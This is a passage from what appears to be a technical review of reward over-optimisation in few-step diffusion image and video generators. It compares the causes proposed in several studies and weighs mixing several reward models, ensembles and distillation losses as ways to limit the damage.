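| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL, flattened reward | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

AlignProp lowered PickScore, and flattening the reward reversed the drop. But flattening also raised the training reward by seven points, which would be unexpected if it only stopped the generator from exploiting errors. Plain ReFL reached a higher training reward than either AlignProp run without lowering the other scores. Part of the benefit may therefore come from better optimisation. Kim and Sim acknowledge that the human study, with only 17 raters, was too small for firm conclusions.

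Sharp gradients could help explain the fine noise that ImageReward produced in Li and colleagues' student model, since that noise looks like the small perturbations that fool classifiers. One way to test this would be to check whether ImageReward has sharper gradients than the three rewards that didn't produce such noise.

### Which denoising steps learn from the reward

*Flash-DMD* attributes the reward hacking in earlier few-step students to preference training on finished images, which sends the gradient only to the low-noise steps. The layout is already fixed at those steps, so the generator can raise its score only by changing colour and texture. This would explain the oil-painted and smoothed images from Hyper-SD and PSO.

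The argument fits PSO poorly because PSO, as Miao and colleagues describe it, trains every step except the last, which is the least noisy. The paper's own ablation is also mixed. Its main method trains only on high-noise steps, so adding low-noise steps should make the results worse. Compared with the high-noise run that made five reward updates per matching update, training on all steps lowered ImageReward from 0.981 to 0.942 and PickScore from 0.2345 to 0.2331. But it raised HPSv2 from 0.2904 to 0.2925, and also raised CLIPScore and MPS.

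This explanation also does not cover every artefact, since repeated objects and motionless videos are faults of content rather than texture. It cannot explain any hacking in a one-step student, which has no low-noise step.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, had earlier blamed over-optimisation on giving every denoising step the same reward, computed from the finished image. They argue that this ignores the different role of each step and encourages overfitting. Their method, TDPO, trains a small network called a critic to estimate a separate reward for each step. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured over-optimisation with reward models they had not trained on. By that measure, TDPO did better than two earlier methods.

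They also suspected a primacy bias, a network's tendency to overfit to what it learns early in training. To test for it, they periodically reset some of the critic's neurons. Resetting the active ones reduced over-optimisation, while resetting the dormant ones made it worse. They conclude that the active neurons carry the bias and the dormant ones counteract it. A bias in the critic can't explain reward hacking in general, because methods that use the reward's gradient directly, such as ReFL, have no critic.

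Later evidence is less favourable to TDPO. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, used seven methods to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 to an aesthetic score of about 6. FID ranged from 49 to 101, the worst score, which was TDPO's. Training to the same reward score can therefore do very different amounts of damage, depending on the method.

Yan and colleagues still blame timing, arguing that the early steps are too noisy for the final reward to guide them and that the late steps can only exaggerate details. Their method therefore applies the preference reward only in the middle steps, and it had the best FID. But in the late steps it also penalises distance from the original model's image, and this anchor may account for much of the improvement.

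Wang and colleagues trace the problem in Flow-GRPO to a faulty safeguard. Each update compares the new model's probability of a sampling step with the old model's, and training stops reinforcing a good step once this ratio passes a limit slightly above 1. In a flow model each step follows a Gaussian. If an update moves its centre by $\Delta\mu$, the average log-ratio is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log \text{ratio}] = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2\,dt}$$

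Here $\sigma^2\,dt$ is the variance of the noise added in the step. The average is negative, so the ratio tends to stay below 1 and rarely reaches the upper limit on good steps. Training then keeps reinforcing high-scoring samples almost unchecked. Correcting the ratio and balancing the gradients across steps kept the gold score stable at a similar training reward, which is good evidence that the faulty limit contributed to over-optimisation.

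This explanation only applies to methods that use such a limit, and it explains why training goes too far, but not why the reward model is wrong. It also partly conflicts with the account in *Flash-DMD*. Wang and colleagues found that the limit rarely applies at high-noise steps, where over-optimisation persists, but they also found that low-noise steps produce disproportionately large gradients, so both ends of the process have the problem.

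### Damage that doesn't raise the score

Some of the damage may be a side effect that does not increase the reward. Pan and colleagues found that all three reward-training methods they tried made the velocity vectors predicted by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model, 5 to 15 percent longer.

A small increase in length has a visible effect. The finished latent is $x_0 = \epsilon - D$, where $\epsilon$ is the starting noise and $D$ is the total movement. If every velocity grows by a factor of $1+\delta$ without changing direction, the latent becomes $(1+\delta)x_0 - \delta\epsilon$. The noise and the latent are nearly uncorrelated, so the average squared size is:

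$$\mathbb{E}\|x_0'\|^2 \approx (1+2\delta)\,\mathbb{E}\|x_0\|^2$$

Velocities that are 10 percent longer give a latent with about 20 percent more energy, which appears in the image as harsher contrast and sharper edges.

Pan and colleagues estimated how slightly lengthening the velocity would change the reward on 6,400 samples. The reward rose for some samples and fell for others, and the average change was close to zero. They then added a penalty that applies only when a velocity is longer than the original model's. After 200 iterations on FLUX.2, the penalised model had a PickScore of 0.910 and a RealScore of 0.274, compared with 0.905 and 0.240 without the penalty. It also beat both earlier checkpoints of the unpenalised run on both measures, so stopping that run sooner would not have done as well.

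This is stronger evidence than a correlation because removing the excess length improved the images without lowering the reward. Shortening the velocities after training still left the images looking over-sharpened. Pan and colleagues suggest that the rest of the network had adapted to the longer velocities. They don't explain why training lengthens them.

### A weaker reference after distillation

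The explanations so far apply to generators with any number of steps, but Jiang and colleagues propose one specific to distilled models. When reward training starts after distillation, the penalty for drifting usually takes as its reference the student, which has already lost some of the teacher's modes. They call this reference an "impoverished anchor" and argue that it leads to rapid overfitting.

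The three-outcome example from the discussion of reward-tilted distributions helps show when this matters. In that example, the artefact has a reward of 3 and a true quality of −2, while the attractive image has a reward and a true quality of 1. The table shows the results of applying the same reward and weight, $\beta = 1$, to three reference models.

| Reference model | Attractive images | Artefacts | Quality before reward | Quality after reward |
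|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.088 | 0.174 |
| Student with half as many attractive images | 4.5% | 0.1% | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| Student that also makes five times as many artefacts | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.035 | −0.067 |

A student that has lost some good images gains less from the reward, but its quality still rises. Quality falls only when the student also makes more artefacts, because the penalty then does less to keep them rare. A student that makes many malformed images is therefore a poor reference, while one that has lost variety but still makes clean images may be safer.

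Jiang and colleagues support their argument with a four-step student of SD3-Medium. When they trained it on HPSv2.1 after distillation, the training reward climbed, but the reward on test prompts levelled off and the DPG-Bench score collapsed. Keeping the distillation loss on during reward training prevented this. The result fits their explanation, but the distillation loss may restrain the student more strongly than a penalty that uses the student itself as the reference. A cleaner test would use the same penalty at the same strength and change only the reference, from the student to the teacher.

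### Are few-step models more exposed?

Few-step models may be more exposed for two reasons. First, each update can change more of the image, including its layout. Jiang and colleagues point out that a few-step student learns to predict a clean image at every step, so the reward gradient can reach even the first one, whereas ReFL usually trains only the last few steps of a slow model. Second, updates are faster. Jiang and colleagues report 0.43 to 1.21 seconds for few-step training and 9.24 to 10.57 seconds for slow training, so the same computing budget allows roughly ten times as many updates, which gives the student more opportunity to overfit.

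A short gradient path isn't unique to distilled models, though, because reward training often uses only a few steps of a slow model too. In Su and colleagues' experiments, Wan2.1, which is not distilled, used a 40-step schedule in training and 50 steps in testing, yet the reward gradient passed through only one step. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) follows a Flow-GRPO set-up that trains FLUX.1-dev on six-step samples and then generates images in 28 steps.

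Many-step models also exploit their reward models. The falling gold scores that Wang and colleagues report and the longer velocities that Pan and colleagues measured both come from undistilled models. *GARDO* reports that FLUX.1-dev added unnecessary details to its images when Flow-GRPO trained it on HPSv2. *Flash-DMD* describes images from a reward-tuned 40-step SDXL model as oversmoothed, much like those from the four-step PSO student. These examples don't show whether few-step models reach the same damage sooner.

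Pan and colleagues come close to testing the number of steps directly. They took FLUX.2 models that they had already tuned on PickScore and generated images in 28, 10 and 4 steps:

| Steps | RealScore without the penalty | RealScore with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.239 | 0.274 |
| 10 | 0.233 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.189 | 0.221 |

They conclude that longer velocities do more harm with fewer steps. The scores don't support this, because realism fell by almost the same amount without the penalty (0.050) as with it (0.053). One multimodal judge's preference for the penalised model did grow from 9 percentage points at 28 steps to 22 at ten, but it was 20 at four. They also report no result for the untuned model. Any undistilled model produces worse images when run in four steps, so the drop in realism may have nothing to do with the reward.

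### Comparing models at the same reward

A fair comparison would train a slow model and its few-step student on the same reward with the same anchor, then measure their quality at the same reward score or at the same divergence from where each started. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who tuned slow models with ReFL and trained four-step students with a reward and the distillation loss together. The resulting HPSv2.1 scores happen to be nearly equal:

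| Base model | Reward training | Steps | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | None | 50 | 27.15 | 22.11 | 34.76 |
| SDXL | ReFL | 50 | 33.19 | 22.81 | 35.21 |
| SDXL | ReFL with distillation loss | 4 | 32.98 | 22.71 | 35.49 |
| SD3-Medium | None | 50 | 28.40 | 22.18 | 34.90 |
| SD3-Medium | ReFL | 50 | 32.07 | 22.01 | 35.19 |
| SD3-Medium | ReFL with distillation loss | 4 | 32.11 | 22.49 | 35.01 |

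PickScore is the most useful check here because the students' rewards were HPSv2.1 and a version of CLIP rather than PickScore. With SDXL, the slow and fast models gained about the same amount on it. With SD3-Medium, the slow model fell below its starting point while the four-step student improved. The two SD3-Medium models had nearly equal LPIPS diversity, at 0.560 for the slow one and 0.555 for the fast one.

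These results show no sign that the students were more exposed, but they can't isolate the effect of the number of steps, because the distillation loss kept the students close to their teachers and the slow models had no such constraint. A few-step student trained without that loss might do much worse, as the collapse in DPG-Bench suggests.

Best-of-$n$ sampling would let researchers compare a teacher and its student at the same divergence, because its divergence depends only on $n$. They could keep the highest-scoring of every 16 images from each model, then ask people to compare these with randomly chosen images from the same model. If selection helped the student less than the teacher, or made the student's images worse, the student's ordinary outputs would contain more images that the reward model overrates. The test would not measure the effect of a shorter gradient path, because neither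 model's weights would change.

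## Does mixing several rewards prevent the damage?

Mixing rewards helps when one reward model gives low scores to faults that another overrates, but does little when the models make the same mistakes. In few-step video students, mixed rewards have raised benchmark totals and sometimes restored motion that a single reward removed. But researchers designed most of these experiments to raise quality, and rarely optimised against the rewards far enough to see whether a mixture fails later than a single reward.

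### When a second reward helps

Return to the teacher that makes ordinary, attractive and artefact images, with a reward model that wrongly gives the artefact a score of 3. At $\beta = 2$, artefacts made up 20 percent of the student's images. Now suppose that a second reward model agrees with the first about ordinary and attractive images, and that the student trains on the average of the two scores. The result depends on the second model's score for the artefact:

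| Second model's score for the artefact | Average score | Artefacts at $\beta = 2$ | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 20.4% | −0.07 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.3% | 0.39 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.41 |

Adding a second model with the same blind spot changes nothing. If the second model scores the artefact −1, the artefact has the same average score as the attractive image, so it stays 90 times rarer at every $\beta$ and never exceeds about 1.1 percent of images. A score of 0 only delays the problem, because the artefact's average is still higher than the attractive image's, and the artefact becomes the more common of the two above about $\beta = 9$.

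The example averages the scores, but many training losses add them. Adding two rewards at full strength is the same as averaging them and doubling $\beta$. If both reward models have the same blind spot, this raises the artefact's share from 20 percent to 97 percent. Adding a second reward without lowering the weights can therefore make the damage worse.

### An image reward and a video reward

The best-known mixture for a few-step video model is the one in T2V-Turbo. An image reward can't judge motion, so Li and colleagues added a second reward that scores the whole clip:

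$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CD}} - \beta_{\mathrm{img}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{6} r_{\mathrm{img}}(\hat{x}^m, c)\right] - \beta_{\mathrm{vid}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_{\mathrm{vid}}(\hat{x}, c)\right]$$

Each update uses a 16-frame clip from WebVid-10M, a large set of captioned web videos. As in the image version, $\hat{x}$ is the decoded result of the student's single jump. HPSv2.1 scores six randomly chosen frames $\hat{x}^m$ against the caption $c$, and the video model scores all 16 together.

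With VideoCrafter2 as the teacher, the video reward model was InternVideo2 and the weights were $\beta_{\mathrm{img}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{vid}} = 2$. With ModelScopeT2V as the teacher, the video reward model was ViCLIP and the weights were $\beta_{\mathrm{img}} = 2$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{vid}} = 3$. The larger video weights don't mean that the video reward dominated, because the image term is a sum over six frames and the reward models use different scales.

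Li and colleagues trained for only 10,000 updates on up to eight A100 GPUs, with one clip per GPU, so training used at most 80,000 clips. They trained only a LoRA and then merged it into the model, so each sampling step takes no more compute than one of the teacher's.

The four-step VideoCrafter2 student scored 81.01 on VBench, compared with 80.44 for its teacher. The four-step ModelScopeT2V student scored 80.62, compared with 75.75 for its teacher. The rewards therefore more than made up for any loss from taking fewer steps.

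Li and colleagues also ran a human study with 700 prompts from EvalCrafter, a benchmark based on real users' requests. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose which of two videos looked better, which fitted the text better and which they preferred. They favoured the four-step students over both the 50-step teachers and the plain students, and the eight-step students did better still. The study is good evidence that reward training helped, but not that mixing rewards did, because nobody compared the mixture with a student trained on the image reward alone.

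### What each reward contributed

The evidence on mixing comes from an ablation that removed one reward at a time and scored the four-step videos on VBench:

| Teacher | Rewards | Total | Quality | Fit to prompt | Dynamic degree | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScopeT2V | None | 75.84 | 78.80 | 63.98 | 46.11 | 48.99 |
| ModelScopeT2V | Video | 77.28 | 78.76 | 71.35 | 55.00 | 51.70 |
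| ModelScopeT2V | Image | 79.51 | 81.81 | 70.32 | 38.33 | 64.69 |
| ModelScopeT2V | Both | 80.62 | 82.15 | 74.47 | 66.39 | 60.04 |
| VideoCrafter2 | None | 73.97 | 78.54 | 55.66 | 42.50 | 54.56 |
| VideoCrafter2 | Video | 77.57 | 80.08 | 67.55 | 25.00 | 58.66 |
| VideoCrafter2 | Image | 80.42 | 82.59 | 71.70 | 47.50 | 63.08 |
| VideoCrafter2 | Both | 81.01 | 82.57 | 74.76 | 49.17 | 63.04 |

With ModelScopeT2V, the mixture prevented the losses in motion and colour accuracy that the image reward caused alone. The image reward alone cut dynamic degree from 46.11 to 38.33, while the mixture raised it to 66.39, the same as the teacher's. The image reward also lowered VBench's score for correct colours from 85.72 to 76.45, while the mixture raised it to 89.67. In Li and colleagues' image experiments, optimising too strongly for HPSv2.1 oversaturated the colours. The drop in the colour score may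 be a mild form of the same fault, which the video reward then corrected.

With VideoCrafter2, by contrast, the image reward alone slightly increased motion, while the video reward alone cut it from 42.50 to 25.00. Combining the two gave 49.17, barely above the image reward alone. A video reward that measures agreement with a caption need not favour motion, because a nearly still clip can match its caption well. These results rule out the simple explanation that image rewards reduce motion and video rewards restore it.

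Compared with the image reward alone, mixing mainly improved the fit to the prompt, by 4.15 points with ModelScopeT2V and 3.06 with VideoCrafter2. The quality score rose by 0.34 points with ModelScopeT2V and fell by 0.02 with VideoCrafter2. Dynamic degree has half the weight of each of the other six quality measures, so the extra motion alone added about 2.2 points to ModelScopeT2V's quality score. Since that score rose by only 0.34, the other six measures must have fallen on balance. Aesthetic quality dropped by more than four points, and subject consistency between frames fell from 97.64 to 94.82, although more motion would lower consistency anyway.

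The ModelScopeT2V student trained on ViCLIP, which also supplies three of VBench's nine prompt measures, so part of its gain in fit to the prompt may be circular. The VideoCrafter2 student trained on InternVideo2 instead. Its score for showing several requested objects, which comes from an object detector, rose from 46.20 to 54.65, so at least part of the improvement is real.

Changing the video reward also changed the result. When Li and colleagues trained the ModelScopeT2V student with InternVideo2 instead of ViCLIP, dynamic degree was 52.22 and fit to the prompt was 70.41, almost exactly the same as with the image reward alone. When they trained the VideoCrafter2 student with ViCLIP, dynamic degree was 43.61, lower than with no video reward at all. The main results use the better-scoring video reward for each teacher, which inflates the totals by at most 0.7 points.

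In the sample videos, the image reward alone produced two vases where the prompt specified one, and a second horse that ran into the scene. These look like the repeated objects that HPSv2.1 caused in still images at extreme weights. Neither error appeared with the mixture, but Li and colleagues picked the samples to illustrate its advantages.

By VBench's measure, the paper achieved its aim of breaking the quality bottleneck for both teachers, but it didn't test over-optimisation. Each mixture has only one pair of weights and one length of training, so the results don't show how much further the student could have been trained before its videos got worse, or whether the image reward alone would have made them worse sooner.

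### Three rewards and different training videos

In *T2V-Turbo-v2*, Li, Long and colleagues (2024) distilled VideoCrafter2 again, adding CLIPScore as a third reward. They also changed the training videos, trained all the weights instead of a LoRA, and added motion guidance, which steers the teacher's step towards the motion in the training clip. With 16 sampling steps, the VBench total is 83.52 with motion guidance and 82.93 without it. The abstract gives the total as 85.13, which is the quality score. With four steps, the total is 82.34.

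The new ablation covers every combination of the three rewards, with motion guidance on throughout:

| Rewards | Total | Quality | Fit to prompt | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.02 | 82.78 | 64.01 | 76.39 |
| HPSv2.1 | 79.07 | 82.76 | 64.28 | 81.39 |
| CLIPScore | 80.65 | 83.11 | 70.80 | 76.94 |
| InternVideo2 | 81.37 | 83.02 | 74.75 | 57.50 |
| HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore | 81.24 | 82.13 | 77.66 | 60.56 |
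| HPSv2.1 and InternVideo2 | 82.02 | 84.17 | 73.40 | 58.61 |
| CLIPScore and InternVideo2 | 82.04 | 84.05 | 74.01 | 66.67 |
| All three | 83.52 | 85.13 | 77.12 | 90.00 |

All three rewards together gave the highest total, and the two best pairs beat every reward used alone, which is the strongest evidence that variety helps. Every pair reduced motion compared with no reward, yet all three together raised it to 90.00. With one run per row, that jump could be a real interaction or an unusual run, and it has a large effect on the total. The full mixture scored 0.96 points higher on quality than the pair of HPSv2.1 and InternVideo2, but the extra motion alone contributed about 2.4 points. Aesthetic quality fell from 67.67 to 62.61.

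HPSv2.1 alone had almost no effect here, although it had been the most useful reward in T2V-Turbo. Li and colleagues conclude that the effect of a reward depends on the training data. A lower weight may also explain the difference. T2V-Turbo applied the reward to six frames with a weight of 1, while the new version applied it to two frames with a weight of 0.2, so the total weight on HPSv2.1 in the loss as written fell by a factor of 15.

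The experiments with training data do show that the same mixture can have very different effects. OpenVid and VidGen contain good-looking videos with long, detailed captions. WebVid's videos vary in quality and have short captions. The table compares plain students with students trained on all three rewards, this time without motion guidance:

| Training videos | Total, no reward | Total, three rewards | Dynamic degree, no reward | Dynamic degree, three rewards |
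|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVid | 78.52 | 80.97 | 53.06 | 55.83 |
| VidGen | 77.41 | 80.26 | 78.33 | 93.61 |
| WebVid | 76.15 | 81.34 | 84.72 | 48.89 |
| OpenVid and WebVid | 73.30 | 81.00 | 61.94 | 45.28 |
| VidGen and WebVid | 78.49 | 82.93 | 75.56 | 61.39 |

The rewards raised the total by two to three points on the datasets with long captions and by four to eight wherever WebVid was included. Li and colleagues suggest the gains were smaller with long captions because the reward models can't process them in full. HPSv2.1 and CLIP accept at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and InternVideo2 only 40, so most of a detailed description never reaches them.

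Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. They trained on VidGen and WebVid together, and the score for fit to the prompt was 78.33 when they applied the rewards only to the WebVid clips, but 74.49 when they applied them to both sets. Part of the pattern may still be a ceiling effect, since the plain student trained on OpenVid and WebVid together was the worst, and that combination also gained the most.

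The last two columns are less encouraging because the three-reward mixture cut motion in every run that included WebVid, and by more than 40 percent on WebVid alone. Motion rose only with the long captions that the reward models can't fully process. Some of the lost motion may have been unwanted flicker, which the dynamic degree metric doesn't distinguish from real movement. Even so, including a video reward in the mixture doesn't guarantee lively videos.

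In one set-up, mixing three rewards, one of them a video model, did not prevent over-optimisation when the consistency loss left out the prompts on which the rewards acted. Li and colleagues applied the consistency loss only to VidGen clips and the rewards only to WebVid clips, and the colours of the generated videos became distorted. The distortion went away when the consistency loss covered both sets. This is the most direct result on the question, although the evidence is a few sample videos.

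### CLIPScore with HPSv2.1

CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 look like natural partners, because pushing CLIPScore too hard makes images less attractive, while pushing HPSv2.1 too hard weakens their fit to the prompt. Jiang and colleagues tested the pair on a four-step student of SD3-Medium, with distribution matching kept on as an anchor:

| Reward | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | Aesthetic score | DPG-Bench |
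|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 35.21 | 28.05 | 22.06 | 5.58 | 85.10 |
| HPSv2.1 | 34.41 | 32.91 | 22.51 | 5.90 | 85.04 |
| PickScore | 34.34 | 31.77 | 22.97 | 5.90 | 84.86 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 34.17 | 31.66 | 22.39 | 6.10 | 84.61 |
| CLIPScore and HPSv2.1 | 35.01 | 32.11 | 22.49 | 5.89 | 85.30 |

Training on a single reward gave the best result on that reward's own measure. Combining the two rewards came close to both, scoring 0.2 points lower on CLIPScore and 0.8 lower on HPSv2.1. On PickScore and the aesthetic score, which neither reward trains directly, the combination was no better than HPSv2.1 alone. It had the highest DPG-Bench score, but by only 0.20. Jiang and colleagues call the result more balanced and superior, but the scores support the first claim better than the second.

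This comparison also can't show that mixing prevents over-optimisation, because the anchor had already kept the single-reward students from degrading. All four scored at least 84.6 on DPG-Bench, compared with 82.4 before the second stage of training. A larger weight on the mixed reward did lower the DPG-Bench score.

### Several rewards without a distillation loss

A harder test is to remove the distillation loss altogether. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, with a method they first called R0 and later Reward-Instruct. They had noticed that the reward gradient in an earlier method, Diff-Instruct++, was far larger than the distillation gradient, and concluded that the distillation loss was an inefficient way to restrain the reward.

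Their argument for mixing assumes that the reward models all give high scores to the same good images, while the artefacts that each one scores highly are random and not shared with the others. Images that score highly on every model should then be good. This is the favourable case in the three-outcome example.

R0 starts from a pretrained diffusion model and trains it to produce an image in four steps. Leaving out a term for classifier-free guidance, the objective is:

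$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \hat\omega_i\, \frac{r_i(x_\theta, c)}{\lVert \nabla_x r_i \rVert}\right] - \lambda\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

Here $x_\theta$ is the finished image, $\hat\omega_i$ is the chosen weight of reward $i$, and $\theta_0$ are the pretrained parameters. Training treats each denominator as a constant, so it only scales the rewards' gradients to the same length before they are weighted. The last term penalises changes to the generator's parameters. R0 also varies the amount of fresh noise added at each step, so that the student trains on a wider range of styles and layouts.

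In one experiment, Luo and colleagues weakened the weight penalty and switched off the random noise mixing. Training on ImageReward, CLIPScore or HPS alone produced poor images, but training on all three together produced reasonable ones. This tests mixing more directly than the video ablations do, because little else restrained the rewards. With both restraints restored, a student trained on one reward still made oversaturated images, and adding more rewards improved quality.

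They then removed the weight penalty, and the student collapsed even with several rewards. Mixing rewards therefore reduced the damage but couldn't replace an anchor. R0 has no distillation loss, but its weight penalty is an anchor that acts on the generator's weights, not its images.

The evidence in both experiments is sample images. The main comparison has scores:

| Model | Steps | HPSv2.1 | CLIPScore | ImageReward | FID (lower is better) |
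|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (fine-tuned) | 25 | 30.19 | 34.28 | 0.81 | 29.11 |
| Reward-guided consistency distillation | 4 | 31.44 | 29.14 | 0.67 | 52.01 |
| Diff-Instruct++ | 4 | 31.83 | 29.22 | 0.72 | 55.52 |
| R0 | 4 | 33.70 | 32.13 | 1.22 | 33.79 |
| R0+ | 4 | 34.37 | 32.97 | 1.27 | 37.53 |

FID is the most useful column, since the other three measure the kinds of reward that R0 combines. R0's FID is a little worse than the base model's and far better than those of the two methods that keep a distillation loss. R0+, which also applies the rewards to the student's intermediate predictions, scores higher than R0 on all three rewards but has a worse FID, so the trade-off between reward and realism remains.

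The comparison is probably unfair to the older methods. Luo and colleagues ran their own versions of both and report that they collapse when trained with HPSv2.1. Yet in the original experiments with reward-guided consistency distillation, people preferred the student trained with HPSv2.1 to its 50-step teacher 57 percent of the time, so the settings must have differed in some important way.

### Weights and conflicting gradients

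How much protection a mixture gives depends on its weights. In the three-outcome example, raising the faulty model's weight from one half to three quarters raises the artefact's average score from 1 to 2. The artefact's share at $\beta = 2$ rises from 0.5 to 3.4 percent, and it now keeps growing as $\beta$ increases. Equal influence is a sensible default because nobody knows in advance which model is faulty, but giving the models equal coefficients in the loss doesn't produce it.

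Luo and colleagues ran into this with a plain weighted sum, in which CLIPScore never rose very high. Write $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the gradients of two rewards with respect to the image, and $\theta$ for the angle between them. A small step along $g_1 + g_2$ changes the first reward in proportion to:

$$g_1 \cdot (g_1 + g_2) = \lVert g_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert g_1 \rVert\,\lVert g_2 \rVert \cos\theta$$

Suppose the first gradient has length 1, the second has length 10, and the two conflict only slightly, with $\cos\theta = -0.2$. Their sum has a component of $1 - 2 = -1$ along the first gradient, so the step lowers the first reward. If both gradients are first scaled to length 1, the component along each is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, and both rewards rise. With two equally weighted rewards, scaling always works unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, but this isn't guaranteed with three or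 more. A step in the generator's weights also won't follow the image gradient exactly.

Normalising the gradient has a drawback that Luo and colleagues don't discuss. Near a reward's maximum, the gradient normally shrinks, so the reward changes the student less. Dividing the gradient by its length removes this slowdown. This may be one reason why R0 needs the weight penalty.

Conflict between gradients is sometimes useful, because it protects the image when one reward model favours an artefact and another penalises it. A method that removes every conflict could also remove this protection.

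### Errors that reward models share

Language-model researchers have studied the same problem with ensembles, in which several reward models learn the same task and training uses their combined score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds, and measured true quality with a larger gold model, as Gao and colleagues had. To imitate disagreement among annotators, they also mislabelled a quarter of the data in some experiments. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

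- The mean of the five scores.
- The lowest of the five scores.
- The mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises answers that the models disagree about.

Taking the mean offers the least protection, because one model that badly overrates an answer can still raise the average. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, taking the mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, while the other two methods did not. Compared with the average single reward model, all three methods improved the final gold score by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones.

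Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The lowest score and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, but stopping it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance. As in the image and video experiments, combining rewards worked best with a constraint on drift.

T2V-Turbo, R0 and Jiang et al.'s DMDR all combine rewards in a weighted sum, which behaves like the mean. In the three-outcome example, taking the lower of the two scores would give the artefact −1 instead of 1 and cut its share to less than 0.01 percent. But taking the lower score is risky when the reward models measure different things. A plain photograph that fits its prompt perfectly should score high on CLIPScore and lower on an aesthetic predictor, and neither score is wrong. The lowest score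 is also meaningless unless all the models use the same scale.

How much averaging can help depends on how similar the errors are. If $k$ reward models each have error variance $v_e$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is:

$$v_e\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If the error variance is nine times the quality variance, only a tenth of a gain in score is real. Averaging three reward models with independent errors raises the real part to 25 percent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging three models raises it to only 11 percent, and adding more models cannot raise it above about 12 percent.

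*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking in language models but didn't eliminate it, because all the members made some of the same errors. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the language model converges to the one that is optimal for the average reward, and is therefore biased if that average is biased.

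HPSv2.1 and PickScore, two rewards used for image generators, both started as CLIP models before learning from human preferences. Mixing them with CLIPScore therefore resembles using an ensemble with shared pretraining, which is the less effective kind. ImageReward is built on a different model, BLIP, but it also shrinks the image before scoring it. Of the video models, ViCLIP uses CLIP's text encoder, while InternVideo2 uses a separate one based on BERT, an older language model.

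The T2V-Turbo-v2 ablation slightly supports choosing less closely related reward models. HPSv2.1 with CLIPScore had the lowest quality score in the table, below the student trained with no reward, while pairing either one with InternVideo2 gave a score above 84. In the first version of T2V-Turbo, however, the ModelScopeT2V student did better with ViCLIP than with InternVideo2. Measuring how strongly the reward models' errors correlate would settle the question, but none of these studies did so.

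Most image reward models shrink pictures before rating them, so mixing these models cannot restore fine detail. Luo and colleagues therefore added a different signal. They fine-tuned a copy of the diffusion model on low-resolution images and pushed each output towards the original model's score and away from the copy's. The sample images became clearer.

### Newer ways to combine rewards

Two methods from 2026 go beyond a fixed weighted sum. Both are for diffusion models in general, not specifically for few-step students. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trains on several rewards at once and uses the same diffusion features for all of them, which reduces computation and is meant to reduce interference between rewards. It found that hacking is worst with rewards that a program can check. A model trained only on GenEval simplified its pictures and left out the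 backgrounds, which GenEval does not score. Adding other rewards restored the missing content in the sample images.

That result shows that a mixture is most dependable when the second reward covers a quality that the main reward doesn't measure at all. This is easier than correcting a reward model that gives high scores to bad images, because the second reward only has to measure the missing quality.

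*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that earlier methods hack their rewards partly because they apply one constant target to every prompt, and that stopping early only halts training before the collapse. It instead draws on Pareto comparison, in which one image beats another only if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. This avoids choosing weights for the rewards and rules out any image that is worse than another on all of them.

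Pareto comparison alone would not rule out the artefact in the three-outcome example. The artefact scores 3 and −1 on the two rewards and the attractive image scores 1 and 1, so neither is better on both. An image with an extremely high score from one faulty reward model can avoid being ruled out however many low scores it gets from the others. Excluding it still requires a judgement about how much one reward should count against another.

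## Can the distillation loss keep the reward in check?

Keeping the distillation loss on during reward training reduces exploitation, and in the most direct test it worked far better than adding the reward after distillation. It can't prevent exploitation entirely, because a large enough reward still outweighs it.

The distilled student can be a poor reference for limiting drift during reward training. *Reinforcing Few-Step Diffusion Models via Shadow Posterior Matching* (Xiu and Li, 2026) gives two reasons why the original teacher can't simply take its place. The usual penalty compares how two models move from one noisy latent to the next, but a four-step student and a 50-step teacher have no steps in common. The student's last step also adds no noise, so it has no transition probability to compare. The remaining option is to compare the distributions of the two models' finished images,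 which distribution matching already does.

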